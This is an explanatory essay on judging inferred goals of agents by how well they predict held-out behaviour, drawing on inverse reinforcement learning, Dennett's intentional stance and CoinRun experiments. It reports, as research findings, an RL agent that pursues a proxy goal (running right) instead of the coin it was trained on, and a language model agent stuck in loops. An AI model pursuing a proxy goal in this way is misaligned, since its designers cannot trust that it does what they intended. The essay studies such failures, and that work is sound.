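# Testing an inferred goal by how well it predicts one agent's behavior in new situations

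## What is tested, and the ideas needed to follow it

A goal attribution is the claim that a particular system, such as a person, an animal or a trained neural network, behaves as if it were pursuing a stated goal. Researchers usually write the goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to each state or action, and assume that the agent acts to make the long-run total of those numbers large. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward function and an algorithm finds behavior that earns reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers the reward function from a record of behavior.

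An inferred reward function can be wrong, so it needs a test. Adam Shimi, an AI alignment researcher, asked on an online forum how to check whether a reward function, inferred or simply given, predicts what the system in question actually does. Shimi could find no reference for this. The usual IRL setup starts from a true reward that the experimenter knows and the inference algorithm does not. The experimenter trains a new agent on the inferred reward and measures how much of the true reward it earns. Shimi objected that this retraining test shows whether a reward is good for learning a task, which is a different matter from whether it predicts one specific system. (Shimi's own tentative proposal was to train many policies on the reward and compare their mixture with the system's actions.)

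Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, studied 52 people who steered a simulated pedestrian past traffic under a 30-second limit, and 47 people from an earlier study who drove a simulated car on a highway. They inferred reward functions from most of the episodes and held out the rest. The crossing task has its own score, which rewards forward progress and an early finish and penalizes collisions. A retraining test would train a new agent on the inferred reward and measure how well it scored on the task. A prediction test measures how often the model picks the participant's action. In the held-out pedestrian episodes, the standard method's top choice matched the participant's action 54.9% of the time, compared with 64.7% for a version that limits how far ahead the modeled person looks. On the highway,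 the figures were 62.9% and 71.8%. An agent that crossed quickly and safely every time would do very well on the retraining test but would poorly predict the actions of a participant who hesitates or walks into a car.

Which test to use depends on what the reward is for. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) separates two uses of IRL. One is building an agent with an expert's preferences, as when engineers taught a model helicopter a human pilot's maneuvers. The other is predicting another agent's behavior, such as the routes taxi drivers take. Retraining suits the first use. For the second, the survey describes withholding some of the recorded trajectories and comparing them with the learned policy, so parts of an answer to Shimi already existed.

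They have not become the norm. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) reports how well agents solve maze and kitchen tasks with the recovered reward, and *IR³* (2026) checks a reward inferred from a language model by training a new model on it. *Hybrid-AIRL* (2025) uses both kinds of measure: the share of visited states in which the learned policy picks the expert's action, and the learning curves of new agents trained on the reward.

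### States, rewards and Q-values

A mouse in a corridor of four squares can illustrate the terms. The mouse starts on square 2, with a crumb on square 1 and a piece of cheese on square 4. A state is a description of the situation that includes everything relevant to what happens next, which here is just the mouse's square. The actions are left and right. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, for instance "on square 2, go right with probability 0.7".

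Now suppose someone proposes that the mouse values cheese twice as much as crumbs. As a reward function, that is 2 for reaching the cheese, 1 for reaching the crumb and 0 for any other step, with the episode ending at the first bite. Later rewards usually count for less than immediate ones, so each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The discounted return is the resulting total:

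return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, going left from square 2 earns a return of 1. Going right twice earns 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.

The Q-value of an action, written Q(s,a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. The word "expected" matters when the world is partly random, which this corridor is not. On square 2, Q is 1 for left and 1.8 for right. On square 3, it is 2 for right and 1.62 for left, since a mouse that steps back to square 2 can still turn round and collect the cheese two steps later. Q-values express the later consequences of a reward function as values of the actions available now, so an observer can check them against the agent's choices.

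### From Q-values to a likelihood

A perfect maximizer of this reward always goes right. If the theory demanded perfection, a single step to the left would refute it, and almost every goal attribution about a real creature would fail within minutes. The standard remedy is the Boltzmann policy, which makes better actions more probable without making them certain:

p(a|s) = exp(β Q(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s,b))

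The sum runs over all the actions b available in the state, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The number β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the mouse chooses at random, and as β grows it approaches perfect choice. With β = 1 it goes right with probability 0.69 on square 2 and 0.59 on square 3; with β = 5 the figures are 0.98 and 0.87. Both times the mouse is less reliable on square 3, because a mistake there costs less. That is a substantive assumption about how agents err, and some agents do not err that way. (Some papers, among them Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin (2012), in *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide by a temperature where others multiply by β. The temperature is 1/β.)

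The planner is the assumed rule that turns a reward function into a policy. Here it consists of the Boltzmann rule and the assumption that the mouse works out its Q-values correctly. Without a planner, a reward function predicts no behavior. The pedestrian study illustrates how much the planner can matter. Kim and colleagues changed the planner and gained accuracy, but the reward they inferred was consistent with the one the standard method found, so the gain is hard to credit to a better account of what people wanted.

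Given a reward and a planner, the likelihood of a record of behavior is the probability that the model assigns to it. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the usual form, which treats the choices as independent once the Q-values are fixed and multiplies their probabilities together:

p(actions | reward) = p(a₁|s₁) × p(a₂|s₂) × …

Suppose the mouse goes right twice and eats the cheese. At β = 1, the likelihood of these two steps is 0.69 × 0.59, or about 0.41. Under a rival reward, where the crumb is worth 2 and the cheese is worth 1, their likelihood is about 0.13.

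Maximum-likelihood IRL picks the reward function under which the observed actions are most probable. Bayesian IRL instead gives every candidate a probability. It starts with a prior probability for each reward function, multiplies it by the likelihood of the observed actions, and rescales the results to sum to 1, which gives a posterior distribution over rewards. If the mouse's two possible reward functions started out equally probable, the one that favors cheese now has a probability of 76%. IRL can also be applied to artificial agents. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) applies a one-step version to a language model's moves in a grid world.

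Two steps are little evidence, and some uncertainty would remain after any number of steps. A reward of 2 for reaching square 4, whether or not the cheese is there, yields exactly the same Q-values in this corridor as the cheese reward, and so the same likelihood for anything the mouse could do there. Doubling every reward while halving β also leaves every probability unchanged. Arora and Doshi trace the general problem to Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who noticed that many reward functions can explain the same observations, including one that is zero everywhere, under which every action is optimal.

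### Why prediction is the standard

One could look for a goal inside the system, so treating predictive success as evidence for a goal needs a defense. The classic one comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. *True Believers* (1981) describes a strategy for predicting behavior called the intentional stance. The predictor treats the object as a rational agent and works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world, and what it ought to want. The predictor then expects it to act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs. Dennett holds that a system whose behavior this strategy predicts reliably and in quantity is a believer in the fullest sense. *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) adds that this is so "whatever its innards".

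The standard is too easy to meet if the goal can be chosen to fit behavior we already know about. Dennett gives the example of a lectern. If we treat it as a rational agent that believes it stands at the center of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there, we correctly predict that it will stay put. Dennett replies that this gives us no predictive power we lacked before, because we already knew what the lectern would do and tailored its desires to fit. Any record of behavior can be fitted the same way. A reward function that gives 1 for exactly the actions already observed and 0 for everything else fits the record perfectly but is useless for predicting new behavior. A useful test therefore predicts behavior that played no part in choosing the goal, and checks whether the goal improves on predictions made without it.

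In Dennett's chess example, a player usually has many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen are worth considering. Knowing that the player wants to win may not be enough to predict the next move, but it rules out most of the alternatives. A test that counts only exact matches would miss much of this information, which is one reason to have the model state probabilities.

Dennett also accepts that two rival interpretations might predict a system about equally well, and better than any others we can devise, but thinks this possibility is negligible in practice for human beings. It is not negligible for simple systems, since the thermostat in Dennett's example could just as easily be regulating the water in a tank. The mouse in the corridor resembles the thermostat more than it resembles a person.

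Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, emphasizes prediction in new circumstances rather than prediction in general. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Shah compares two programs that play tic-tac-toe. The first reads the rules and searches for the best move. The second looks up each position in a giant table of moves. They play identically until someone reverses the rules so that three in a row loses. The searching program still plays optimally, while the table program loses to any half-competent opponent. "It is trying to win" described the first program well and the second poorly, but no number of games under the original rules would have shown the difference. Shah proposes that a goal-directed agent is one whose behavior in new circumstances we can predict by working out what would best achieve some goal. Shah excludes "goals" such as following one particular policy, but admits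 to having no theory of which goals should count.

IRL has inherited much of this philosophy. Arghal, Chen and colleagues, in *Introducing Project Telos*, connect IRL with radical interpretation, the tradition of Donald Davidson and David Lewis, in which an interpreter assumes that an agent is rational and then attributes to it whatever goals help explain its behavior. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) finds no established method for attributing goals to such agents and argues for examining their internal representations as well as their behavior. Internal evidence may be needed for claims about how an agent represents its goal, but behavior can still refute the claim that the agent behaves as if it had one.

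### Which goal, how goal-directed, how competent

Three questions are easy to confuse: which goal a system pursues, how strongly its behavior is directed at a goal, and how good it is at achieving what it pursues.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer which goal an agent has, and a well-known experiment shows why the agent's competence is not enough to identify that goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end, generally ignoring the coin. Its skills had carried over to the new levels, but "it wants the coin" was the wrong description of its goal. Its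 behavior still fit both "move right" and "move to the wall", and further experiments were needed to reject the second.

A system's degree of goal-directedness has to be measured differently. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) quantifies Dennett's criterion as how much better than chance the best-fitting Boltzmann policy for a goal predicts what the system does. Its example is a mouse that heads for the cheese 80% of the time, with a utility of +1 for getting it and −1 for missing it. The best-fitting β is log 2, about 0.69. The average log probability of the mouse's choices is then −0.50, against −0.69 for a coin toss, so its goal-directedness is 0.19 out of a possible 0.69. A mouse that always fled the cheese would score the full 0.69, because the cheese's location would fully determine its behavior. The definition doesn't require testing on held-out behavior,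 so with a rich enough set of candidate goals, a high score could come from fitting alone.

Other work on this question uses different definitions. *Agents and Devices* (2018) computes the probability that a system is an agent with a goal rather than a device that maps inputs to outputs. Shimi knew of this work and reasonably set it aside, because a system can be more likely to be an agent than a device even when every candidate reward predicts its next action badly. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) takes the goal as given and measures how fully a model applies its capabilities to it. Most of the models tested did not apply theirs fully.

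A policy that predicts an expert's actions more accurately can also be less competent at the task. Ratia and colleagues tested IRL methods on a simulated sailing task in which the expert earned a total reward of −11.76. One method's policy agreed with the expert's in 90.9% of states and earned −1,630, while another agreed in only 85.4% and earned −395. Most of the loss came from a few wrong actions that involved sailing into the wind. The second policy would be the better autopilot, even though the first is better for predicting the expert's next move.

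A low fitted β can mean that the agent is bad at pursuing the proposed goal, or that the proposed goal is wrong and the agent is competently pursuing something else. It can also hide a systematic error. Arghal and colleagues mapped the move a language model would make on each square of a grid and found neighboring squares where each move led to the other, so the agent would go back and forth forever. They ask how close to optimal an agent must be to count as goal-directed. A prediction test can leave that threshold open, but it has to account for these loops, because a Boltzmann policy treats each move in the wrong direction as a random error when the agent would make the same move every time.

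### The steps of the test

1. Choose the held-out behavior, actions of the same agent that will play no part in inferring the reward or tuning the planner. It should include situations in which rival goals predict different actions.
2. Write the goal as a reward function and state the planner. If the reward is to come from IRL, infer it from the remaining behavior only, and fit β there too.
3. Compute the policy for the held-out situations and record a probability for every available action. Guard against leakage, meaning any route by which the actions to be predicted reach the model first.
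4. Score the probabilities against what the agent did, usually with the log score, the average logarithm of the probability given to the action taken.
5. Compare that score with chance, with rival goals and with a behavioral clone, a model that copies the agent's actions and contains no goal. Estimate the ceiling as well, the best score that the agent's own variability allows.
6. Simulate behavior from the fitted model and compare its features with the real thing, for example how often the agent fails or doubles back. Where they differ, find out whether the reward or the planner is at fault before rejecting the goal.

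## Turning a proposed goal into predicted actions

Since a reward function predicts nothing without a planner, every score in a prediction test is a score for the two together.

The mouse in the corridor shows how much the planner can matter. Suppose there are two held-out cases. Starting on square 2, the mouse goes left to the crumb, and starting on square 3, it goes right to the cheese. One candidate reward makes the cheese worth twice the crumb, and the other makes the crumb worth twice the cheese. We can join each to a Boltzmann planner (with β = 5) that looks all the way ahead, or to one that looks a single step ahead and counts everything later as zero. The average log probability of the two moves is then:

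| Reward | Looks all the way ahead | Looks one step ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese worth twice the crumb | −2.08 | −0.003 |
| Crumb worth twice the cheese | −2.08 | −0.003 |

A coin toss would score −0.69. Both rewards score much worse than that with the far-sighted planner and almost perfectly with the short-sighted one. The two moves suggest that this mouse takes whatever food is next to it, but they carry no information about which food it prefers. A tester who tried only the far-sighted planner would have rejected the right reward along with the wrong one.

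### Rules for choosing an action

The simplest planner always picks the best action, but this rule doesn't settle what to predict when several actions are equally good. Such ties are very common on a grid, where going east and then north takes as long as going north and then east. The tester then has to decide how to divide the probability among the tied actions. An equal split is the neutral choice, but it is wrong for an agent with habits. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) gives the example of someone who always walks to the grocery store through a park, although another route takes the same time.

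Perfect choice also gives every inferior action a probability of zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single slip ruins the log score of an otherwise excellent prediction. A fixed error rate ε avoids this. The modeled agent picks one of the k best actions with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise picks at random from all n available actions:

p(a|s) = (1 − ε)/k + ε/n for each of the best actions, and ε/n for each of the others

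With ε = 0.2, a mouse that prefers cheese goes right 90% of the time on both square 2 and square 3. The Boltzmann policy with β = 5 gave 98% and 87%. A fixed error rate suits slips that don't depend on the stakes, such as those caused by a sticking joystick. The Boltzmann policy suits an agent that has trouble telling close options apart. If the training data include both mistakes that lose little reward and mistakes that lose a lot, they can help to decide between the two policies.

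Both rules treat errors as independent, but people often repeat the same error. In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) imagine a commuter who has three routes to work and takes the slightly longer route A four days running. A Boltzmann model with a known reward still predicts the shortest route, B, on day five, because in that model a person's earlier choices don't affect their next choice in the same situation.

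Laidlaw and Dragan found that this matters for real players of Overcooked, a game in which two people cook and deliver soup together. The game defines the task, so the reward was known, but the Boltzmann planner predicted players' actions no better than random guessing in all three kitchen layouts. Most of the failure seems to be due to the planner, because a model that kept the same reward and changed only the planner did far better. Players may also have cared about something besides soup.

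One way to make the planner more realistic is to replace the constant β with a function of the state, as Lerner (2024) does in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*. The modeled person can then be careful in some states and careless in others. But as long as β stays positive, the best action is still the most probable one in every state, so a person who reliably makes the same mistake still appears to be making random errors.

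Limiting how far the agent looks ahead can produce consistent mistakes. The short-sighted mouse takes the crumb from square 2 every time, even if it prefers cheese. Kim and colleagues made their pedestrian model more accurate by limiting lookahead. They build one policy for each search depth, all with the same reward, and mix the policies with weights that depend on the state. Unlike the mouse's planner, which ignored rewards beyond its search depth, their model includes a learned estimate of them. Limiting lookahead also has some independent support from an earlier experiment they cite, in which models with a shortened horizon explained people's choices better than one that looked all the way ahead.

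Forgetting also causes patterned errors, and *More Than Irrational* (2025) models it with a planner whose memory is imperfect. For simplicity, the paper assumes that the modeled person and the observer both know how the environment behaves. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which compares economists' and computer scientists' versions of the problem, finds relatively little work on inferring the rewards of agents with bounded rationality. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, the usual assumptions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models either.

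### Shimi's mixture of trained agents

Shimi's forum question came with a tentative answer that avoids writing down a choice rule at all. The tester collects many different initial conditions and trains an agent on the candidate reward from each one. Averaging the N resulting policies gives a probability for every action in every state:

m(a|s) = (π₁(a|s) + π₂(a|s) + … + π_N(a|s)) / N

The tester then compares these probabilities with what the system does. Training replaces the planner here, so the predictions include whatever mistakes such agents tend to make after that much training.

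This assumes that something like the same training produced the system. For a neural network whose architecture, training levels and learning algorithm are on record, that is reasonable, and the mixture may reproduce systematic errors that no Boltzmann policy would. For a mouse or a person there is little reason to expect it. Laidlaw and Dragan also trained an agent on the Overcooked reward by having it play with copies of itself, and it too predicted human players no better than chance. (They trained it to play optimally and did not mix many agents, so this is an imperfect test of Shimi's idea.)

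A good score from the mixture supports the claim that training on the proposed reward could have produced the agent, but it does not show that the agent pursues that reward. For example, new agents trained on the coin reward in the original CoinRun levels would probably learn to run to the end of the level, as the first agent did. Their mixture would then correctly predict that the first agent ignores a coin placed elsewhere, although that agent was not pursuing the coin.

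The averaging step also discards information. Suppose half of the trained agents always pass an obstacle on the left, half always pass it on the right, and the system passes it on the left ten times. The averaged policy gives each pass a probability of 0.5, so the whole record has a probability of about 0.001 and the average log score is −0.69, the same as for a coin toss. Keeping the policies separate and reweighting them after each observation works better. The first pass still has a probability of 0.5, but the agents that go right then get zero weight, so every later pass has a probability of 1 and the average log score rises to −0.07.

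Laidlaw and Dragan's own planner works in this way, and it is the closest published relative of Shimi's proposal. It treats the person as having picked a whole policy π at the outset, with better policies more probable:

p(π) ∝ exp(β J(π))

J(π) is the policy's expected return. Each observed action then shifts the probabilities toward policies that would have produced it, so after four days on route A the model predicts route A again. There are far too many policies to list, so the method trains a neural network that turns random inputs into varied but mostly competent policies. In Overcooked, the method predicted players almost as well as a behavioral clone trained on other people's games. It needed no human data in advance, and each prediction used only earlier moves from the same game, which lasted less than three minutes, so there was no leakage. The method assumes that people are close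 to optimal, so it would do badly on someone who plays very poorly.

### Opposite goals, identical behavior

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that data on an agent's behavior can't determine both its planner and its reward. They define a planner p as any function that takes a reward function R and returns a policy, and call a pair (p, R) compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π. Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p that makes (p, R) compatible with π. To prove it, they choose the planner that ignores the reward and always returns π.

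Some compatible pairs are obviously silly, such as an agent that wants nothing and simply acts as it does, or one that greedily maximizes a reward of 1 for doing whatever π does. The most troubling pair is an agent that perfectly minimizes −R, because it behaves identically to one that perfectly maximizes R. In the corridor, the mouse that prefers cheese compares returns of 1 and 1.8 from square 2 and goes right for the larger. A mouse that hates food, and hates cheese twice as much as crumbs, faces returns of −1 and −1.8. If it always takes the worst option, it goes right too. The same thing happens with Boltzmann planners if β can be negative, because changing the signs of both β and the reward leaves every probability unchanged.

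Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the agent's whole policy, which leaves nothing to predict. Real testers know only part of the policy, so held-out cases can still expose a reward that merely copies the recorded behavior. No such test can rule out the opposite pair, which negates both the planner and the reward, because the two negations cancel in any environment.

Armstrong and Mindermann give a less artificial example, in which a poker player with a very strong hand calls after their opponent, Bob, has been betting confidently. Perhaps the player wants Bob's money and has worked out that Bob probably has the weaker hand. Or perhaps the player is attracted to Bob, wants him to win, and takes his confidence as a sign that he will. The two rewards are exact negatives, but each predicts the call when combined with its own way of estimating Bob's cards. In practice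 we would watch what the player does when Bob's hand is known, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that even then we would be relying on many assumptions about people.

Preferring the simplest pair does not help identify the intended one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any compatible pair can generate the policy, and a few extra instructions turn the policy into one of the silly pairs, so the programs for those pairs are always close to the shortest possible. The opposite pair is about as simple as the intended one because minimizing takes about as much code as maximizing. Accounting for the program's running time does not help either.

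They also argue that the intended pair is much more complex than the silly ones, because it has to specify all of a person's biases, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This is a conjecture, and it is open to objection. If human behavior comes from something like goals and a flawed planner, the intended pair might be the shortest way to generate that behavior, and the silly pairs, built on top of it, would be slightly longer. Similar reasoning would also seem to imply that simplicity can't help physicists separate the laws of nature from the initial conditions, which few physicists would accept. The objection is much weaker against the opposite pair, because the choice between a goal and its reverse would depend on a difference of a symbol or two.

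A good score on a prediction test therefore never identifies a single reward unless the tester restricts the planner on other grounds. Armstrong and Mindermann call these restrictions normative assumptions. Assuming that the agent is at least roughly competent excludes the perverse mouse.

### When the assumed planner is wrong

Researchers usually restrict the planner by assuming a specific one. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate) lists the three most common assumptions as optimality, Boltzmann rationality and the related causal entropy maximization, and notes that human behavior is much more complex than any of them. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that, when actions are continuous, an arbitrarily small error in the assumed planner can cause an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward.

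Steinhardt and Evans worked through an example in a 2017 essay. Alice has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and does it on the last possible day. An observer tries to infer how much she values finishing. If the observer assumes that she chooses optimally apart from Boltzmann noise, then after six days of waiting the observer is very confident that finishing is worth less to her than the effort, since a rational agent would either start at once or never start. When she finally does the work, the observer attributes the whole sequence to noise, and the estimate returns almost to where it began. An observer who allows for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give immediate outcomes too much weight, never becomes confident that Alice doesn't care.

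Steinhardt and Evans also explain why an accuracy score may fail to expose such mistakes. Suppose someone does a boring job for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A model that assumes the person loves boring jobs is right 99% of the time. A model with the correct goal could be right every time, but small errors about the person's plan could easily bring its accuracy below 99%. Steinhardt and Evans grant that it is reasonable to expect the correct model to win by predicting finer details of how the person works. But they note that simple models of word sequences predicted text better than models built on grammatical structure, even though linguists had good reason to think that structure was there. The two models of the worker make clearly different predictions only when a shortcut to the goal appears, which a person who loves boring jobs would ignore.

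Some disagreements about an agent's goals remain even when the predictions are accurate. Steinhardt and Evans imagine Bob, a smoker who would go on smoking even if a perfect treatment for addiction existed. The theory that he values smoking predicts his behavior accurately in many different situations, but they still doubt that it describes his values. The goal attribution "Bob acts as if he values smoking" could pass every prediction test and still be a poor guide to helping him.

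### Learning the planner from data

If we can't trust an assumed planner, we might learn one. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this with simulated agents in mazes of 14 by 14 squares. Some agents were short-sighted, some misjudged risks and some gave in to nearby temptations. A neural network with the structure of a planning algorithm learned to predict the agent's policy from a maze and a reward. To get around Armstrong and Mindermann's result, Shah and colleagues assumed that an agent plans in the same way in similar mazes. That doesn't rule out the opposite pair, so they also assumed either that the true rewards are known for some of the mazes or that the agent is close to optimal.

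The main measure of an inferred reward was how much true reward an optimal agent would earn by following it. Averaged over all the simulated agents, this was 89.5% of the maximum for the method that used known rewards. It was 79.7% when the same network was trained to imitate a Boltzmann planner and 67.0% when it was trained to imitate an optimal one. But when the simulated agent was optimal, an exact planner reached 98.1%, compared with 86.9% for the method that used known rewards, because the network's approximation errors outweighed the benefit of its flexibility.

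Shah and colleagues also measured how well each pair predicted the agent's moves in new mazes with the same rewards but different walls. For the optimal agent, the best predictor was a network that learned the planner and the reward together, with neither of the two further assumptions. It predicted 72.4% of moves correctly, but its reward earned only 2.6% of the maximum. The exact planner predicted only 25.7% of moves, compared with 20% for random guessing among the five available actions, although its reward earned 98.1%. Shah and colleagues point out that high accuracy is hard to reach because several moves are often equally good. The learned planners faced the same ties, but may have learned how the simulated agent broke them. Either way, a flexible planner can predict well even when the reward paired with it is nearly useless as a description of the goal.

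Schwarzer and colleagues train a network to infer reward directly from behavior, without a planner, using examples where the reward is known. In one test, a simulated robot hand only gestured toward where an object should go. An agent trained on the inferred reward scored 0.822 for keeping the object close to its target, compared with 0.903 for an agent trained on the true reward and about zero for three methods that imitated the gestures. The method requires new behavior to come from the same kind of agent as the examples, and all of its demonstrations were simulated. Predicting the agent's next action from the inferred reward still requires a planner.

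Elhadad and colleagues leave out the reward instead. Their system, GRAIL, learns one policy for each candidate goal by imitating an agent known to be pursuing that goal. Given the start of a new path, it picks the goal whose policy would have chosen actions closest to the observed ones. They compared three versions of GRAIL, each using a different imitation method, with a system that learns a policy for each goal by reinforcement learning. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine how often the system is right when it names a goal with the share of that goal's cases it finds. A perfect score is 1.

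| Behavior in a grid world | Candidate goals | Share of path seen | GRAIL | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same one of several shortest paths | 2 | 20–40% | 1.00 | 0.3–0.5 |
| Needless turns before each step | 6 | 30% | 0.77–0.84 | 0.57 |
| Shortest paths | 6 | 30% | 0.79–0.92 | 0.87 |
| Shortest paths | 2 | 30% | 0.93–0.96 | 1.00 |

The gain is therefore more than 0.5 for a systematic habit, and Elhadad and colleagues report a gain of roughly 0.1 to 0.3 for the agent that makes needless turns. On a simulated robot arm with noisy movements, GRAIL gained up to about 0.4 over a different reinforcement-learning system. The advantage disappears when the agent is optimal and there are few goals. It can also disappear when data are scarce. With two goals and only 10% of the path visible, all three versions of GRAIL did slightly or much worse than reinforcement learning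 at recognizing the goal of the agent that made needless turns.

GRAIL shows how much a planner gains from learning an agent's habits. But each policy imitates past behavior toward a known goal, so GRAIL can't propose a goal that is missing from its list. Elhadad and colleagues also did not test it in environments that work differently from the ones it learned in. A reward combined with an explicit planner at least makes a prediction in such environments.

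### Two rules for the tester

The tester should fit β and any other adjustable part of the planner on the training data only. In the mouse example at the start of this section, the far-sighted planner scored −2.08 on the two held-out moves. If the tester tuned β on those same moves, the best value would be 0, which makes every choice random. The score would rise to −0.69, the same as a coin toss, which would hide the planner's clear failure. If there is too little training data to estimate β, the tester can estimate it from tasks where the agent's reward is known. Schwarzer and colleagues list several studies that estimated people's β or their mistaken beliefs in this way.

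The tester should choose several planners before looking at the held-out behavior and report the results under each. A reasonable set would include a planner with a fixed error rate, a Boltzmann policy, a planner with limited depth, and one that allows for stable habits. If one reward predicts better than its rivals under all of them, the evidence for it does not depend on a particular theory of how the agent makes mistakes. If the ranking changes with the planner, the tester should publish all the results and look for situations in which the competing pairs of reward and planner predict different actions.

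## Choosing which behavior to hold out

Many records of behavior contain few situations in which the rival goals would lead to different actions. If a tester holds out decisions at random from such a record, any rival goal that fits the remaining decisions will usually predict the held-out ones too. The table lists six ways to choose the held-out cases, roughly from least to most demanding.

| Held-out behavior | What it can expose | What it cannot separate |
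|---|---|---|
| Random decisions | A model fitted to accidents of the record | Goals, habits and memorized routes |
| Whole trajectories | A model that only continues paths it has partly seen | A goal and a habit that lead to the same paths |
| Unseen states | A memorized table of states and actions | Goals that coincide in this environment |
| New layouts | A goal confused with something that used to accompany it | A goal and a simple rule such as "approach the coin" |
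| Changed dynamics or constraints | A fixed route or rule | A wrong goal and a failure to adapt |
| Altered consequences of an action | Behavior that doesn't depend on its consequences | Goals that the new consequences serve equally well |

The order is a rule of thumb, since a new layout that changes nothing important tests less than a well-chosen unseen state. Better held-out cases also can't separate every pair of rewards. Langosco and colleagues use a distinction from Amin and Singh, who studied why IRL cannot always identify a reward. Some rewards, such as a reward and its double, rank all behavior the same way, so no experiment can separate them. Others fit the agent's behavior equally well only because it has never been in a situation where they favor different actions, so held-out cases that include such a situation can help separate them.

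### Why neighboring steps are not independent

Suppose an agent walks 20 squares down a corridor and the tester holds out every fifth step. A model that assumes the agent keeps moving in the same direction will predict nearly all of the held-out steps, even though the model contains no goal. A random split makes this kind of prediction easy because almost every held-out step has neighbors in the training data.

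The likelihood formula multiplies the probabilities of separate choices. This is valid if the state includes everything that affects the choice, but the state rarely does. A pedestrian who has decided to cross after the red car acts on that decision for several steps, and a mouse may be hungry throughout one session and full throughout the next. In both cases, nearby steps share a cause that the model leaves out, so its errors cluster in consecutive steps.

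This makes a score look more precise than it is. If each trajectory contributes m held-out steps, and the scores of any two steps in it have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average score is larger than it would be for independent steps by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 100 trajectories of 20 steps and ρ = 0.5, the factor is 10.5, so the 2,000 steps carry about as much information as 190 independent ones. The tester should hold out whole trajectories and treat the trajectory as the unit when estimating uncertainty, for example by resampling trajectories instead of steps. If the agent's condition changes from day to day, the unit should be the day. If the agent is still learning, the held-out trajectories should come after the training ones.

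A model may still use the earlier steps of a held-out trajectory to predict the next one, as Laidlaw and Dragan's model did in Overcooked. Any model compared with it should then get the same steps as input.

Even whole held-out trajectories often pass through the same squares as the training data. A tester can go further and hold out every decision the agent made in certain states. A memorized table of squares and actions has no entries for those states. A reward function with a separate number for each square has much the same problem, because the training data may do little to determine the numbers for squares the agent never visited. To carry over to new squares, the reward has to depend on features that recur, such as whether a square contains a coin.

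### The coin in the corridor

An invented example shows how the choice of split changes the verdict. In training, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with a coin at the right end, and it goes right 90% of the time. There are three candidate explanations: it wants the coin, it wants to reach the right end, or it has a habit of going right. Each gives a probability of 0.9 to the action it favors and 0.1 to the other. On a random split of the training decisions, all three therefore have the same average log score:

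0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 = −0.325

The tester now moves the coin to the agent's left, and the agent still goes right 85% of the time. Under the coin explanation, the probability of going left is 0.9, so it scores 0.85 × ln 0.1 + 0.15 × ln 0.9 = −1.973. Under the other two, the probability of going right is still 0.9, so they tie at −0.435.

To break that tie, the tester puts the coin back at the right end and builds a wall so that the only route to it starts with a step left. The agent goes left 30% of the time.

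| Held-out behavior | Wants the coin | Wants the right end | Habit of going right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random training decisions | −0.325 | −0.325 | −0.325 |
| Coin on the agent's left | −1.973 | −0.435 | −0.435 |
| Route to the right end starts leftward | −1.643 | −1.643 | −0.765 |

The habit has the best score, or ties for it, in every row. But in the last row even the habit scores worse than random guessing, which would score −0.693, so every candidate fails. The agent goes left more often when the route requires it, which a pure habit can't explain, so the tester might next propose that it sometimes plans a route and sometimes just goes right. Testing that proposal would require new held-out cases, because the tester thought of it after seeing these.

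The number of decisions needed also depends on the comparison. When the coin is on the left, about five independent decisions are enough to put the expected gap between the coin goal and the right-end goal two standard errors from zero. In the last layout, about 800 would be needed to show, to the same standard, that the habit is worse than guessing.

### CoinRun and the maze network

CoinRun is the best-known real case of this kind. Langosco and colleagues' agent kept running to the end of the level after they moved the coin, which left "move right" and "move to the wall" as candidate goals. To tell these apart, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, as "move right" predicts.

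The critic, the part of the training algorithm that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. A tester who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have predicted that the agent would stop there. That prediction would have been wrong, even though the critic was trained together with the policy.

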